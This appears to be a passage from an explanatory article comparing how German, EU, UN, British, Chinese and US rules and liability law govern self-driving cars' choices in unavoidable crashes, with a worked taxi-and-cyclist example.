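Germany was the first country to publish official ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Its transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, who published twenty rules in June 2017. The rules were only advice, but parliament made some of them law in 2021.

### Germany's rules and the 2021 Act

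*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the commission's report, puts people before animals and property. It says engineers should program a car to hit a dog or a fence if that prevents an injury to a person. In an unavoidable accident, the car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, whether a car should hit a child or an older person. The headline quotes him as saying, "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

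The rule on personal characteristics also prohibits engineers from offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries can be reconciled if "general programming" means measures such as braking early and leaving cyclists more room, which reduce injuries without selecting a victim. The commission also wanted the state to license automated cars only if they cause less harm than human drivers. It therefore accepted adding up harm when judging the technology as a whole, but not when deciding whom a car should hit.

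The Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since July 2021, allows Level 4 vehicles to drive in approved areas. They must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system may not give people different weights based on personal characteristics.

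The Act therefore made two of the commission's rules binding: the priority of human life and the ban on using personal characteristics. It left out the ban on offsetting victims, the permission to reduce the number of injuries and the protection of uninvolved people. The number of people in a vehicle is not a personal characteristic, so the Act's wording doesn't settle whether a car may count them.

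### May a German car minimise the number of victims?

The main argument against counting victims comes from Article 1 of Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects to save others, even if the passengers might have only minutes to live. On this reasoning, the state may not approve software that steers into one cyclist to spare two people in a van. Daimler took a similar view of German law when it disowned von Hugo's remark about saving the person in the car.

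Supporters of harm minimisation rely on Article 2, which protects the right to life. The court has long held that it also obliges the state to protect people's lives from others. Supporters argue that if the state forbids cars to take the path with the fewest expected deaths, more people will die, and that these people have dignity too. But the judges in the airliner case considered this duty and held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means. Supporters therefore have to show that harm minimisation does not violate dignity.

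Their best reply is that the two decisions differ in timing. A pilot who shoots down an airliner kills particular people who are already on board. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) points out in *Tod durch Algorithmus* ("Death by Algorithm") that automated driving lets us regulate in advance, for the first time, how an accident unfolds. When engineers write the rule, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the rule lowers everyone's risk of dying, each person has a reason to agree to it, and it treats nobody as a mere object.

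But a rule that lowers total expected harm does not always lower everyone's risk. When the taxi comes round a bend and meets a broken-down van, braking in lane puts no risk on the cyclist. Moving into the cycle lane gives her an expected harm of 0.08, while the passenger's falls from 0.06 to 0.03 and the two people in the van avoid a combined expected harm of 0.28. Someone who drives as much as she cycles gains from the rule, but someone who cycles everywhere and never gets into a car faces more risk without any benefit.

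The case for counting lives is stronger when everyone is already in danger. Suppose a car's brakes fail and three people are standing across its lane, so that it must hit either one of them or the other two. The commission thought it seemed reasonable in such cases to choose the option that kills the fewest people, but its members could not fully agree and recommended further study.

Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies an otherwise criminal act if it is the person's only way to avert a present danger and the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. The prevailing view is that several lives do not outweigh one. Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, complains that the debate about cars concentrates on this weighing and neglects the section's other conditions. The present-danger requirement poses a problem for engineers because nobody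 is in danger when they write the software. Mitsch also asks when a car's forward movement starts to count as an attempted crime.

A human driver who kills one person to save several also acts unlawfully in Germany, but a court may excuse him because he was under pressure that an engineer programming a car does not face. The commission noted that courts make this judgement afterwards, from the circumstances of the case, and that engineers cannot readily turn it into a general instruction.

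A German manufacturer can program its cars to reduce injuries generally, but may not use age or sex to choose between people. Programming a car to endanger an uninvolved person in order to reduce total harm would be legally very risky. Minimising the number of victims among people who are already in danger is easier to defend, but no German court appears to have ruled on it.

### European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and cars that park themselves. It does not cover a private car that could drive itself anywhere.

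In an emergency, the vehicle must brake or steer to prevent any crash its designers could reasonably have expected, and must keep the danger to its passengers and everyone else on the road as low as possible. This is probably the closest binding law comes to requiring cars to minimise suffering. But the regulation doesn't define how to measure harm or add up the risks to different people, so the Munich planner with equal weights and a planner that minimised only total risk could arguably both comply.

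Three further provisions limit how a car may distribute risk:

- If every option endangers human life, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics, as in Germany.
- Protecting people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting those inside it.
- The system "should" take into account how vulnerable the road users involved are.

The second provision rules out a car that always puts its occupants first, which is what Mercedes would build, according to headlines in 2016. It does not stop a manufacturer from putting pedestrians ahead of passengers. The third is weaker because it uses "should" rather than "shall". It is also hard to reconcile with the ban on using personal characteristics. A planner can treat all pedestrians as more vulnerable than people in cars without using those characteristics, but it would be using age if it treated an eighty-year-old pedestrian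 as more fragile than a thirty-year-old.

None of these provisions mentions the number of victims. But the regulation defines risk as unreasonable when the total risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a human-driven vehicle in similar service. Koopman's objection to single scores applies here, since the total risk could fall while the risk to cyclists rose.

The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation with effect from March 2026. The amendment changed how authorities assess vehicles and added requirements for automated parking, but left the provisions on unavoidable harm unchanged. A European Commission (2025) document helps manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements.

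The EU has also received advice that goes further than its law. In 2019 the European Commission set up an independent expert group, chaired by Bonnefon, which published 20 recommendations the following year. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It recommended judging how the car distributes risk at all times, including in ordinary driving. On this view, a car's behaviour in a crash can be ethical if it follows from a continuous effort to make roads safer and to treat categories of road user more equally.

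The experts also recommended that automated cars not increase the risk to any category of road user. Cars might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to protect them as well as everyone else. This recommendation resembles Koopman's set of thresholds. The Munich researchers used the experts' work when they chose their planner's principles. A manufacturer can ignore the advice and still get its vehicle approved.

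### The United Nations regulation

A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to use it.

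The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 28 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The text will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

Both versions require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must prove this with a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Under the January draft of the template, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a system facing an unavoidable collision "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Since "its" refers to the collision, this sentence alone requires the car to try to reduce the severity of the collision it has, but not to choose the less harmful of two possible collisions. The draft sets no numerical performance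 requirements, so it contains no formula for severity.

During the final drafting, at a meeting in May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a car may meet, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July. A car's planning software can minimise harm while giving insects almost no weight, but a legal definition has to either include or exclude them.

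### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Through these principles, the government must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make British roads safer overall. The Act doesn't rank possible victims or specify whether a car should minimise total harm. Ministers could cover the distribution of risk in the principles, and in June 2025 they asked the public for evidence on what to include. They planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

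A fleet that is safer on average but injures more cyclists could meet both of the Act's aims, unless ministers wrote a separate principle to prevent it.

China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research and development in automated driving in July 2025. Under them, developers should put people and safety first, but following them is not a condition for approving a car. Binding requirements come from national technical regulations. China's delegate told the UN group in January 2026 that China was basing its regulations on the UN template and adding more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

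The United States has no federal safety regulation written for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and they must report certain crashes. NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, regardless of which rule the car's planning software uses.

NHTSA asked for public comment on the UN template in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (January 2026). The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the template into its own regulations, though the template could influence American regulators. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would give NHTSA more authority over automated vehicles and replace the varying state rules with a federal framework.

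NHTSA's voluntary guidance of 2016 included a section on ethics, in which the agency noted that safety, mobility and obeying the law can conflict. It asked manufacturers to resolve such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. The agency dropped the section a year later. It announced another update to its guidance in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

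US states decide whether and where driverless cars may operate, and their rules mostly concern permits, insurance and traffic law. California has required manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to improve the safety of the "occupants and/or other road users". This exception gives engineers a legal basis for programming a car to cross a solid line when safety requires it. But "and/or" leaves unclear whether the car may protect its occupants by putting someone else at greater risk. The EU provision at least partly answers that question.

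In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 39003, a voluntary standard that gives guidance on ethical considerations in the design of autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers can use it to check that their engineers considered the relevant questions and documented their reasons. The standard covers how a company designs its decision-making but does not specify which outcome the car should choose, so two manufacturers could both follow it and build planners that steer in opposite directions.

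### How liability affects the design

Where the rules leave a choice open, a manufacturer will consider which design is likely to cost it more in court. A car that swerves into a cyclist has left its lane and hit someone who was in no danger, and its records may show that its planning software estimated the harm to her beforehand. If the car had instead braked in its lane and hit a van, the manufacturer's lawyers could say that it did what a careful driver would have done. Jenkins noted that the law also tends to treat doing harm more harshly than allowing it.

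Suppose each unit of harm costs $10 million in damages. Suppose also that there was oil on the road, so the company has a 20% chance of paying if the taxi brakes and hits the van, but an 80% chance if it takes the cycle lane. These figures are invented.

| | Brake and hit the van | Take the cycle lane |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Expected cost if the company pays only when at fault | $0.68 million | $0.88 million |
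| Expected cost if the company always pays | $3.4 million | $1.1 million |

A company that pays only when it is at fault saves money if its car brakes, although braking does three times as much harm as the alternative. If the company must always pay, it saves money by minimising harm. Liability rules can therefore change what a car does, even if no regulator examines the car's planning software.

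Germany is closer to the last row of the table. The keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, must compensate anyone the vehicle injures, even if the keeper is not at fault, with few exceptions. A company that builds and runs its own taxis would therefore have a financial reason to minimise total harm. A company that sells its cars to private owners has less reason to, because the keeper's insurer pays first and must show a defect to recover the money from the manufacturer. Similarly, in Britain the insurer of an automated car pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

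Braking doesn't always protect the manufacturer from liability. If the next lane was clearly empty, an injured person could argue that a safe design would have used it. The EU regulation mentions evasive steering as well as braking. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Under them, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The EU approval rules already require a vehicle to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and when the vehicle deliberately crosses a lane marking shortly beforehand.

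Courts have little experience of judging a manoeuvre that engineers chose in advance. American courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits and asking whether a safer alternative was available. This test suits a harm-minimising planner, because the company can show that the design prevents more injuries than it causes. But the court will hear from an injured cyclist and not from most of the people the design has saved, because they will never know that it saved them.

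A written calculation can also anger a jury. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a burning Ford Pinto. There was evidence that managers had put off cheap improvements to the fuel system to save money. A planner that trades one person's risk against another's is easier to defend, since the company gains nothing from the trade. But if the planner measures harm in dollars, as Teller and Lombrozo's penalties easily could, a lawyer will compare it to the Pinto case anyway.

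EU initiatives have dealt with approval and civil liability but not yet with criminal liability, according to *Regulating driving automation in the EU*. An engineer who works on an EU-approved car could therefore be prosecuted in one member state for a decision that would be lawful in another.

### The taxi and the van under three regimes

Investigators in Germany, elsewhere in the EU or California would first ask why the taxi could not stop. German traffic law requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. The EU regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour", and California forbids driving faster than is safe for the conditions. If the taxi took the bend too fast, the company is in legal trouble whichever way the taxi steered. Suppose instead that the taxi was going at a proper speed and slid on oil its sensors could not have detected.

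In Germany, the taxi may not use anyone's age or sex to decide. The Act's requirement to reduce harm favours the cycle lane, at 0.11, but the commission's rules on offsetting victims and protecting uninvolved people count against it. The company could argue that a 2% chance of killing the cyclist is not a sacrifice, and that anyone riding on the road is involved in traffic. But that argument is untested and the manoeuvre would be deliberate, so the company's lawyers would probably tell the engineers to brake and hit the van. They probably wouldn't recommend hitting the bollard, because the commission thought nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others.

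Under the EU regulation alone, the taxi may not mount the pavement to protect its passenger, because that would put the passenger's safety above the pedestrian's. The duty to minimise risks to everyone favours the cycle lane, but the provision on vulnerability requires the planner to take particular care of the cyclist, without specifying how much. The planner would have to multiply her harm by about 3.4 before the cycle lane scored worse than the bollard, and by about 3.9 before it scored worse than hitting the van. An approval authority could reasonably accept the cycle lane, the bollard or the van if the manufacturer explained the choice.

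In California, no regulator would have decided beforehand which path was right. State law normally keeps cars out of cycle lanes except to park, turn or leave the road, so if the taxi hit the cyclist there, a court would initially presume that the company was negligent. The company could answer that a prudent driver would have done the same, and cite the safety exception in the state's rules. If the taxi braked instead, the people in the van could sue over its design, and the company might have to prove that the benefits of always braking in lane outweighed the risks. The van's passengers would show the jury the car's estimates, 0.34 for the path it took and 0.11 for the one it rejected.
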